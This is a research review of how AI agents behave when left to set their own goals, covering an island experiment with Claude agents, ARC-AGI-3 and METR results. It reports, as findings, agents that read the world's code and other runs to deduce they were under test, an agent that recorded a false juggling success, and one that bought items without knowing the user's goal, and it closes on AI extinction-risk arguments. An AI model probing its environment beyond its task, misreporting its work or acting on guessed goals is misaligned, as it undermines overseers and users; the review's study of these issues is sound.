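Thirteen agents started in the same place with the same files, and each ran for thirty hours. They used Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, inside the programming assistant Claude Code. The agent, which the researchers named Eko, received a text list of every object's position, size and colour instead of a picture of the island. It had six commands: move to a point, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The highest platform, the Spire, was too tall to reach with a simple jump from the platform below. The designers had also hidden a rule for the agents to find,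 under which the rock produced new cubes if it landed hard enough.

Every hour, a reset cleared the agent's context and restored the island, so the agent lost whatever it had built. It kept a diary of events and a separate file of general knowledge and techniques. Five minutes before each reset, the agent received a message to update both.

Unlike Voyager, Eko did not have to propose a task at any step. It chose its own activities, but the harness kept it active by sending the same reply whenever it stopped: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." The resets also helped keep agents active. When the researchers relied only on the assistant's own summaries of a long session, agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idling loops.

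The researchers also had to cut the agents off from everything except the island. In early runs without this isolation, some agents read the code that defined the world or found other runs and interacted with them. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing.

### Thirteen different histories

Agent 9 tried to climb the Spire in its first hour and failed. It had recorded that the rock couldn't be placed, but it tried again from higher up and succeeded. It then stacked cubes on the rock and reached the top in the second hour. In the third hour it noticed that throwing the rock had produced a new cube, and it repeated the throw several times to make sure. It spent most of the fourth hour spelling its name with 31 cubes. After accidentally throwing the ring into the ocean, it built a heart in memory of the ring.

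Other agents invented stricter challenges. Agent 13 set out to put a cube on all eleven platforms in one session. Agent 1 placed eight cubes around a monument and hopped from one to the next without touching the ground. Agent 2 built a memorial to several lost objects, walked around it, and stood at its centre for the rest of the session (Wright, 2026, *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island*). Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, told Wright that Eko seemed like a kind of animal, "but an alien animal".

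The agents began identically but soon diverged. Eight reached the Spire, the earliest in hour 2 and the latest in hour 30. Four built a tower at least ten blocks high. Agent 12 never stood on a raised platform and spent most of its time making pictures on the ground. Since the island was the same for every agent, the differences probably began with chance variation in the model's output, which the agents' notes then carried forward.

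The best example of an agent judging its own success comes from Agent 10, which was trying to juggle two blocks. It wrote a program that reported ten perfect cycles, recorded the achievement and built a "Juggler's Monument" to mark it. Later it tried for 50 cycles and got a perfect result in 2.4 seconds. It concluded that this was impossible, because a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall. The program had been catching each block just after releasing it.

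Agent 10 cancelled the record and added a longer wait between cycles. Its first corrected attempt failed on the second cycle. After lengthening the wait again, it completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds and corrected its notes. Agent 10 had recorded the original false success with complete confidence and celebrated it, but later gave it up even though nothing on the island would have marked it as wrong. This is good evidence that the agent could judge its own work.

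### What thirty hours taught them

Cloos and colleagues set four goals for the thirteen experienced agents and thirteen newcomers, including putting objects on the Spire. The newcomers used the same model but had empty memory files. Each agent had an hour per goal on a fresh copy of the island.

| Goal | Experienced agents | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Build many five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
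| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing any platform | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | No clear advantage | No clear advantage |

The island starts with enough cubes for only two five-block towers, so an agent that built more must have known how to make cubes with the rock. The best of the experienced agents built 16 towers, and the best of the newcomers built six. On the last goal, the newcomers may have learned what they needed within the hour.

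The researchers then edited some agents' memories to check that the notes caused the improvement. When they erased every mention of the rock technique from Agent 2's files, it built two towers instead of six, while its scores on the other three goals stayed the same. They ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each goal. This is convincing evidence that the notes helped Agent 2 build towers, but the researchers selected the agents whose memories they edited, and there were only three.

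The agents learned about this island, but the experiment can't show that they learned more from free activity than they would have from assigned practice, because the comparison group had no practice at all. Agents that had spent thirty hours on sensible exercises might have done even better.

### A technique the designers did not know about

The most impressive discovery was about throwing. Agent 1 had found that a block thrown straight up from the ground reached a height of 19.55, just below the top of the Spire at 20. It expected a throw during a jump to reach about 26, but the block reached 32.24. Agent 1 suspected that the block was inheriting some of the agent's upward speed. If so, a block thrown while falling should not go as high as one thrown while standing still. Agent 1 tried this, and the block reached only 16.27.

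The explanation was right. The island's code sets the velocity of a thrown object to

*s***d** + 6**u** + 0.35**v**

where *s* is the requested speed (at most 10), **d** is the direction of the throw, **u** points straight up with length 1, and **v** is the agent's own velocity. Jumping makes the last term point upward, and falling makes it point downward.

The designers had not asked for that term. OpenAI's Codex added it while writing the island's code, and the designers learned of it only through the agents. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the agents produced something both novel to the designers and learnable by them. It was a minor discovery about a small world, but nobody had set it as a puzzle, and the agents could not have read about it.

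Six of the thirteen agents made the discovery. No agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5 did, but those runs lasted only ten hours, and only three of the Opus agents had made it by then. After the researchers erased the technique from Agent 1's notes, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it put more objects on the Spire than before, probably because it went back to carrying and placing them, which was slower but more reliable.

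### False beliefs in the notes

Some experienced agents did worse than newcomers. When asked to build the tallest tower they could, two of them built towers only four blocks high, shorter than any newcomer's. According to Agent 7's notes, placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, and it should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief, its towers became significantly taller.

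Agent 12 had written, under the label "verified", that jumping lifted it by about two centimetres and was useless for climbing. It advised its future self not to waste time trying to get onto the platforms. The other twelve agents learned to climb by combining a jump with a move command. This kind of error is hard to correct because an agent that trusts the note is unlikely to make the attempt that would disprove it. A flawed skill in a skill library can do similar damage, but a later failure at an assigned task may expose it. Agent 12 had no assigned task and could spend its time on activities that didn't require climbing.

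The memory file included an instruction to rewrite any belief as soon as it was disproved, and some agents did so. In hour 6, Agent 5 considered the right explanation for the high throws, then abandoned it, and finally confirmed it in hour 23. But agents rarely deleted anything, and their files kept growing. The agents held different false beliefs, so Cloos and colleagues suggest letting them compare notes. That would help with errors like Agent 12's, though agents might also copy each other's mistakes.

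### How much direction the designers gave

The claim that the agents directed themselves depends partly on how much the researchers had told them. Cloos and colleagues describe an agent with "a curious disposition and no goal" on a web page about the project, but in a caption in their paper they write more directly that they ask the agent "to be curious and to explore".

In five extra runs, the researchers removed the character description and replaced most of the agents' instructions with a short note about the workspace and how to reach the island. They found no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description was probably not responsible for that range. Still, five runs could easily miss a moderate effect. The comparison also counted the kinds of activity each agent had recorded, so it would not show whether agents were less persistent.

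These five agents also still had the original memory files. The knowledge file included advice to distinguish verified facts from hypotheses and to write down what would confirm or refute each hypothesis. An agent that follows this advice will look rather like a scientist. The advice may not have produced the throwing experiment, but the researchers can't attribute all of the agents' experimental habits to the model while that file is in place.

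Changing the model made a bigger difference. Five agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 received the full character description but did far fewer kinds of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of the Kimi agents reported making a pattern on the ground. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files. So the description wasn't enough to produce the behaviour, and Opus 4.7 seemed to produce it without the description. But GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 also ran in their own companies' programming assistants, which may explain some of the difference.

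Language models also did the scoring. One searched the records for episodes of play, such as following an unnecessary rule or treating an object as something else, and found about 38 per run for Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi K2.6 and 15 for GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison of three Claude models over ten hours, Opus 4.7's total score was about five times Haiku 4.5's. Each total is the sum of the scores for all episodes, so it partly measures how busy the agent was.

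The researchers sensibly counted only episodes with visible action on the island and told the judge that it could find none. They also hid the models' identities from the judge when comparing Claude models. But the judge still had to interpret the agent's language. Four cubes in a diamond, for example, are a memorial only because the agent called them one, and a model may be too ready to accept another model's description of what it is doing.

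### Three patterns in agents with little to act on

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran an earlier experiment with six models and no simulated world. Each agent could store and search its memories and send messages to a human operator. The prompt told it that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. An agent worked through ten cycles, and its final response in each cycle became a private note to itself for the next. Szeider ran each model three times and sorted the 18 runs into three patterns:

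| Pattern | Runs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out projects | 7 | GPT-5 (3), o3 (3), Grok 4 (1) |
| Experimenting on itself | 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 (2), Gemini 2.5 Pro (1), Grok 4 (1) |
| Philosophising about its own nature | 7 | Claude Opus 4.1 (3), Gemini 2.5 Pro (2), Claude Sonnet 4 (1), Grok 4 (1) |

One o3 agent's output read like the work of a diligent engineer. The agent started from how ants find food, proposed a chemical signal that marks bad routes, and turned this into an algorithm. It analysed the mathematics and wrote a program to test the algorithm. It could not run the program, so it reasoned through the code step by step and found four bugs.

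A Gemini agent's experiment on itself was less convincing. The agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by sending the operator a message, but it started by reading its notes. It then decided that this was still consistent with its nature, which makes the prediction hard to falsify. More usefully, it then predicted only the general type of its next action.

The setting may explain much of the introspection. The agents had almost nothing to investigate except their own text, and the prompt told them that they "exist in cycles". The operator also gave some direction when agents asked for it, for example telling the Gemini agent that the purpose was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it.

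Szeider describes some models as deterministic because each showed the same pattern in all three of its runs. Three runs are a small sample, and Szeider used settings that made the models' output less random than usual. Those settings can't fully explain the consistency, because Grok 4 showed all three patterns at the least random setting. The island runs support the safer conclusion that models have different tendencies when nobody directs them.

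The study also gives a reason to be careful about using models as judges. Szeider had all six models rate how much inner experience each agent had, on a scale from 1 to 10. The same history could receive anything from 1 to 9, depending on the judge. It is easier to observe whether an agent is playing by its own rules than whether it has experiences, but this disagreement is still a reason to repeat the island's play scoring with judges from other companies.

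### Repetition and waiting

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) describes an agent that was instructed to propose a task whenever the user hadn't set one. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, and had a folder of files and a long-term memory. It solved its own tasks well, but chose unimaginative ones: a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker, and several programs that tested for square numbers. These are standard beginner's exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute them to the model's training data.

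The choice of tasks depended heavily on the prompt. The agent didn't look around its folder unless the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often kept rereading the same files. If it didn't record that it had finished a task, it was likely to propose the same one again. Recording the task, the action and the outcome together gave the most varied results. When users asked for more novelty, the agent adjusted its next task but didn't save the request, so the effect soon disappeared.

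This was a very small model by the standards of 2026, so its lack of originality is weak evidence about current ones. But the island agents' goals, such as bowling, basketball, hearts and constellations, also came from human culture, much as Voyager's iron pickaxe came from what people had written about Minecraft. Because the island agents didn't know the rules of their physical world, they could borrow the idea of throwing a block as high as possible and still learn something nobody had told them.

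More capable models don't always start work without a task. *Read and Ignore* placed ten models in simulated public-service settings with records to read and no set task. About 80% of these runs were idle, and only 18.7% led to a product, such as a document, or to a task the agent chose itself. When agents were given an explicit task, 86% of runs led to a product. Agents spent more than a quarter of all their turns rereading files.

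In about a third of the open-ended public-service runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, compared with only 1.2% of runs in an empty sandbox. The difference suggests that agents take the records as a sign that somebody else is in charge. If so, waiting is often the right decision, since few offices would want an assistant to start its own project with their files. Cloos and colleagues note that self-direction can conflict with following instructions. An idle run is therefore poor evidence that a model can't choose a goal, though it counts against the idea that capable models always choose one when left alone.

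*OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents that talked with people and each other on the chat service Discord. At first the agents mostly reacted to messages. Their spontaneous activity rose steeply after the researchers made several changes to the setup, but because of those changes, the researchers couldn't tell how much of the rise came from the agents. The agents didn't earn enough to cover their running costs, and the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

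### Action without a known goal

An active agent may seem to have a goal when it is only continuing what came before. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*. (This is a different Liu from the one who created SPICE.) They took unfinished episodes from simulated household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The model could still see the earlier actions and the current situation, and could either act or ask the user a question.

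Five models each acted in some of these situations. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did. The last two columns separate situations in which earlier actions suggested an obvious next step from those in which the agent still had a choice to make.

| Environment | All situations | Obvious next step | Choice still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 81.3% | 99.7% | 28.9% |
| Science experiments | 36.7% | 60.2% | 1.8% |
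| Online shopping | 94.6% | 100% | 89.2% |

In one shopping episode, the model Qwen3.5-Plus noted that the user's goal was missing. It inferred that the user must have wanted grey curtains because it had itself selected grey ones in the previous step, and it bought them.

Some of this is reasonable goal inference, since someone using a shop presumably wants to buy something. But the agents also often failed to ask questions that would have helped. In a further test, Liu and colleagues gave agents incomplete or contradictory tasks and offered the full description to any agent that asked for the missing information. The agents asked nothing in 82.2% of 2,250 episodes.

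Training is a possible cause. As seven models trained on examples of successful work, they generally paid less attention to the task description and more to the current situation. One model correctly restated that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Activity alone is weak evidence of a goal, including for the agents on the island. They began with no history to continue, but from the second hour onward they started each session by reading their notes, which could make the next step fairly obvious. Agent 12, for example, would look through its list of finished pictures, choose a shape that wasn't on it, and build that.

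The juggling and throwing episodes are harder to explain this way. Agent 10's notes described its juggling as a success, so simply continuing would have meant moving on, but the agent threw out the result and started again. Agent 1 made a falsifiable prediction and tested it. In these episodes the agents had goals in the ordinary sense, because they aimed at a particular result, noticed when they had missed it, and changed their method. Cloos and colleagues chose both episodes as striking examples, so the episodes show that Eko can do this, but not how often.

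### Whether the goals grew

Agent 9 spent its first thirteen hours climbing, experimenting and inventing sports. From hour 15 to hour 30, it mostly laid patterns on the ground, a different one every hour, including a star, an octagon and several constellations. Agent 12 drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat.

Cloos and colleagues count this as repetition with variation, a classic sign of play. It also resembles Zhang and colleagues' example of an agent that keeps rearranging silverware. Both descriptions are accurate. Like a child who draws many similar pictures, an agent can keep producing variations without its goals becoming more ambitious.

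The experiment's design made growth difficult. The island reset every hour, so no agent could finish a structure that took two hours or add to one it had built the day before. Agents could accumulate only knowledge, and there was a limited amount to learn about the island. Some agents were still making progress late in their runs. Agent 11, for example, first reached the Spire in hour 30, although the Spire had been there from the start.

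The researchers plotted how many kinds of activity each agent had tried over time. They used a fixed list of activities, so the curve had to level off, and they acknowledge that this limits what it can measure. The curve would look the same for an agent that had run out of ideas and one whose new ideas weren't on the list. A better test would leave the agents' constructions in place, let the world grow, and run for much longer, with observers who didn't decide in advance what to count.

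## Tests that hide the goal and tests that have no automatic checker

Nobody could say whether an island agent had succeeded, because nobody had set it a goal. In an ordinary benchmark, the designers state the goal and a program checks the result. In some newer tests, the designers either set a goal but hide it from the agent, or state the goal but have people judge the result. During 2026, agents' scores on a prominent hidden-goal test rose from almost zero to almost perfect. Agents seem to have improved more slowly at work that people have to judge, though progress there is much harder to measure.

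### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is a set of 135 puzzle games meant to test whether an agent can explore, work out how a world behaves, find the goal and plan a way to reach it (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The game waits for each move, so fast reactions don't help.

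The designers also tried to make outside knowledge useless. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and they don't rely on conventions such as green meaning "go". A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and collide, or that some of them pursue goals. To keep the games different, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two of them. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. Nobody had written a guide to these games, whereas Voyager could draw on what people had written about Minecraft.

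Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its report that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that a few people have completed each game, though a typical person doesn't complete them all.

A level ends when the player meets its hidden winning condition, and the score depends on how many actions that took. If *h* is the human number of actions and *a* is the agent's,

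level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

where *h* is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs four times as many gets about 6%. Thinking doesn't count as an action. The software stops an agent that has used five times the human number, since it could earn no more than 4% by then.

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. An agent also can't score more for a game than its completed levels are worth, so one that plays three levels perfectly and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%.

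At launch, the four frontier models that the foundation lists all scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. The squared formula makes these results look a little worse than they are. An agent that finished only the first level of every game, using four times as many actions as people, would score about 0.4%. But the models still did badly, because finishing the first level shows little. It is a tutorial, and in some games an agent that presses keys at random will occasionally complete it.

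### Two settings that tripled a score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, up from 0.4% for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the low score puzzled the company because the same model had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's staff examined the attempts and traced much of the confusion to the harness.

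The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record holds only about 42 frames. One level of a game called vc33 takes around 50 actions, so the model could lose the record of its first moves before it finished the level.

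OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarises a conversation that has grown too long instead of cutting off the beginning. On the 25 public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. The official 7.8% comes from a harder set of unpublished games, so it isn't comparable with either figure. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

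Squaring also exaggerates this improvement. An agent that completed the same levels with about 40% fewer actions could have nearly tripled its score. But with the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol also finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI had an obvious interest in blaming the test rather than the model, but ARC Prize's own measurements soon supported the same explanation.

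### GPT-6 Astra

By early September, ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's next model on the 55 games it reserves for evaluating commercial models. Its write-up, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, compares two harnesses. The standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had recommended.

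| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

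The score depends heavily on how much the model thinks before each move with the standard harness, but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. In the bottom row, where reasoning is set to "none", the score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. If "none" means that the model writes no private reasoning, there was none to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting must come from how the adapter handles the history. OpenAI's published scores also combine the two settings, so it isn't clear how much each one contributes in general.

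At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median includes only people who completed the level, which makes the comparison more demanding. ARC Prize found that a frontier model may not understand a game at all, but once it does, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing far more exploration than people, even in games they could solve.

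The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

Astra kept track of games in its notes using a compact shorthand it had invented. One short line could record the order in which to extend one mechanism and retract another. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets the model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find a route, then one for the combat rules, then one for the guards' moving patrols. It wrote another to compare its predictions with what happened. Nobody had told it to divide the problem up this way. The programs played a role similar to that of Voyager's skill library, but within a single game.

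### Whose achievement a better harness is

Developers have built other harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, including Schema and WorldModeler. According to Strands Agents, a software toolkit whose own entry builds on PRO-LONG, PRO-LONG matched their scores with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. PRO-LONG keeps the history in an external log and looks up only the parts it needs. Like OpenAI's settings, it changes what the agent can remember, which suggests that memory was a large part of the problem.

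A harness can also give an agent hidden human help. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers built harnesses around three public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The foundation concluded that such harnesses contain their designers' strategies and don't help with unfamiliar games, so it decided to keep them off the official leaderboard.

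That objection doesn't apply to the Provider Adapter, which contains no advice about puzzles and preserves only the model's own work. The 99.9% is a fair measure of what Astra can do when used as OpenAI intends. The 62.7% is a better measure of a narrower skill, deciding for oneself what to write down. That skill is part of the fourth of the five abilities, keeping what was learned and using it again, and Astra was clearly weaker when it had to rely on that skill.

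Models may also have practised for the test. The foundation's paper warns that a developer could train a model on thousands of generated lookalike games, and describes how this might work with the older ARC puzzles, using a loop much like Absolute Zero's. As a sign of exposure to the older puzzles, the paper reports that Gemini 3 used their standard colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the numbering nor the benchmark's name.

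ARC Prize does not discuss whether Astra had such training. If it had, the result would resemble those for agents trained on generated mazes, which became robust within the space of levels their designers described. But the unpublished games are deliberately unlike the public ones, so simple memorisation is unlikely to explain the result.

### A hidden goal is still someone else's

The foundation lists "goal-setting" among the four abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, and describes it as working out what to aim for without instructions, based on an agent's own drive and on cues in its surroundings. The term is too generous, because the games test goal inference rather than goal generation. Each game has a fixed winning condition that the designers know and the agent has to discover.

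The agent also gets more help than "no instructions" suggests. The official prompt at launch began, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." An agent that reads this knows there is a goal to find, and it learns that it has found it when the level ends and a new one begins. The designers also supply a curriculum, since the first level teaches the basic moves and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The island offered none of this help. An agent that ignored an ARC-AGI-3 puzzle and arranged its coloured blocks into a heart would be acting much like Agent 9, but it would score nothing on the test.

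ARC Prize acknowledges that the games have "deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals" and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. It does not regard Astra as general AI, and is considering how a future benchmark might test open-ended innovation.

Even so, the result should change one part of the sceptical argument, the claim that frontier agents are almost helpless unless someone spells out the goal. That was true in March but no longer true by September, at least in small worlds that give clear feedback when the agent gets something right.

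### METR's longer tasks

Work without an automatic checker is harder to turn into a benchmark, but METR has recently tried. It also needed new tasks because its existing suite had too few that could challenge the best models. In May 2026, METR warned that this made measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Kinniment and colleagues published the update on November 20, and its title describes capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

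Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. On the tasks with checkable answers, the time horizon (how long people need for tasks that an agent completes half the time) has kept growing. It reached about a working week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR's data had shown since 2019.

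The human baseline for this measurement has become weaker. METR used to time professionals on most tasks, but the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates. This is understandable, since timing several experts on a task that lasts weeks would be slow and expensive.

An analysis published nine days later gives an idea of how much this matters. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, asked what happens if the human times are less certain than METR's method assumes. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves were shakier:

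- Allowing for the uncertainty in the human times made the margins of error 14% wider.
- Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR averages only the successful attempts, which probably makes hard tasks look quicker than they are.
- A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Applied to a 40-hour week, that factor gives a range of about 17 to 92 hours. When horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is only a little more than four months of progress. An error that had stayed the same over time would change the date when agents reached a working week, but not the trend.

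The trend may also be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, because those tasks would look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data. Fithian's reanalysis found that for tasks of two to 30 minutes, the time humans take is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI. Fithian recommends checking the relationship again whenever a suite grows to include longer tasks.

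### Designing evaluations and scoring arguments

METR also added tasks that require judgement and relate to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR staff scored the designs.

Newsroom America and Faisal both report that the staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations for this task useful, but that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These findings are compatible if the bar marks a respectable proposal and "useful" means that METR would actually adopt it, which is the most natural reading but not a certain one. On this reading, models have improved at designing evaluations but have not yet produced one that METR would adopt.

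It is hard to judge how far short they fall, because neither account gives the number of designs or raters, or reports how people's proposals would have done under the same conditions. METR's staff design evaluations for a living, and they might reject most proposals from competent outsiders too. A fair comparison would mix designs by people and by models and hide from the raters who wrote them.

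The other judgement task, scoring philosophical arguments, does have a human comparison, and models did worse than people. METR (2026) had already tested this kind of ability when it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's September release. One of the five tasks in that evaluation used Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated conceptual arguments. The November task may well use the same material.

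Philosophical arguments are a sensible choice because nobody can settle them with an experiment or a proof, but this also makes the result harder to interpret. If the correct score is whatever human raters gave, a model loses marks both when it reasons badly and when it disagrees with the raters for good reasons. The test would then measure how closely the model's judgement matches the raters' judgement, and improving the model's judgement would raise its score only up to their level.

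The update has too few judgement tasks to support a curve like the one for time horizons. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move towards creative tasks but was not surprised that models did poorly on them, according to Newsroom America.

### Choosing what to investigate

Designing an evaluation is a limited form of choosing a research question. METR assigns the job, but the model has to decide what is worth measuring and how, so this is one of the more direct tests of the fifth ability, deciding what is worth doing. It is also relevant to the speedup that METR found at Anthropic earlier in November, because people there still choose the research direction.

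Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. It completed some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. METR judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

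A well-specified task makes these choices in advance. In a benchmark, success is already defined, for example as passing the tests or making the program run faster. A researcher has to decide whether speed is the right thing to measure, and a bad choice can waste weeks of otherwise excellent work. METR's observation comes from one task and one model that is now two releases old, so it is more useful as an example of the weakness than as a measurement of it. It is consistent with the study from the summer in which agents received the questions behind unpublished papers and still chose poor hypotheses.

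METR (2026) continued to test open-ended research in its September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, which included Sunlight, a task in which an agent conducts open-ended research and writes a report. The evaluation also drew on 212 benchmark scores that Anthropic supplied. This imbalance is probably typical of the field, which has a lot of evidence about how well models answer questions but very little about how well they choose which questions to pursue.

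### Real requests and tidy tasks

In the same week as METR's update, OpenAI similarly reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite. Faisal also cites calculations by Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published. Naam estimated that the time horizon on real work, at an 80% chance of success, was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives roughly five and eleven hours, which are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam calculates that the gap has about tripled since June.

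These figures don't prove that agents lack judgement, because real requests differ from benchmark tasks in several ways at once. METR points out that ordinary work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the code, while its own tasks suit someone with little or no prior context. An agent may fail an employee's request because it doesn't know the project, and a new hire with excellent judgement might fail for the same reason.

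METR's finding that agents do much worse when it judges their work as a whole is more revealing, because it tests the checker itself. It suggests that some benchmark successes show only that the work passed the check. A task isn't really finished if an employee still has to tidy up the code or rewrite half of it.

### Why the hidden goals fell first

Agents mastered ARC-AGI-3 within six months, but not the task of designing an evaluation. In March, ARC-AGI-3 had seemed to require more self-direction, because its agents didn't know the goal.

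| | ARC-AGI-3 | METR's evaluation-design task |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Fixed but hidden | Stated in general terms |
| Sign that the agent has succeeded | The level ends | None until people judge the design |
| Scoring | Automatic, by number of actions | By METR's staff |
| Change | From 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months | From "clearly below" to "borderline above the bar" in a year |

The most plausible explanation is that games give quick, clear feedback. An agent can try something, see what changes and correct its idea of the goal within a few moves. Developers can use the same feedback to train it. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, and choosing a research direction has both problems. It may take months to find out whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

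In April, *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation's paper, made the related prediction that reasoning models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and it gives exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Astra's result counts against the claim about knowledge, because Astra played better than most people even though the designers had removed nearly everything a model could have learned from text. If OpenAI had trained Astra on similar games, this evidence would be weaker. Nothing in METR's results counts against the claim about feedback.

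The two kinds of progress have no common scale, which weakens the comparison. A percentage can climb from 0.5 to 99.9, but "borderline above the bar" is the judgment of a few people on a few tasks. Moving from clearly inadequate to borderline acceptable in one year might be quite fast, in which case the measurement lags as well as the ability.

Removing the automatic checker also doesn't turn a task into a test of goal generation. In METR's judgement tasks, people choose the assignment and decide what counts as good work, so an agent could do well by learning what METR's staff like, which is still goal inference. An original research question is harder to reward this way because its value may not be visible when it is proposed. For example, judges looking for a car would have given Picbreeder's alien face a low score, even though its eyes later became the car's wheels.

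## Whether AI risk depends on agents choosing their own goals

The first three premises of the sceptical argument are about whether today's agents are autonomous. People often add a fourth, that an AI that cannot direct itself cannot be dangerous. If that were true, agents' weakness at choosing what to work on would be good news for safety. Self-direction would plausibly make an AI more dangerous, but that doesn't mean an AI without it can do no serious harm.

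### Why self-direction might matter

If an AI had to work against people's interests for months without help, its instructions couldn't cover every obstacle it would meet. It would have to set new goals, notice when a plan had failed, and distinguish important problems from trivial ones. Agents are still weak at some of this, such as recognising that an approach to a research question has failed.

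Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, defend a narrower version of the premise, which concerns only human extinction. They examine a standard argument that AI could cause it:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Philosophers call this the orthogonality thesis.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses a risk of extinction.

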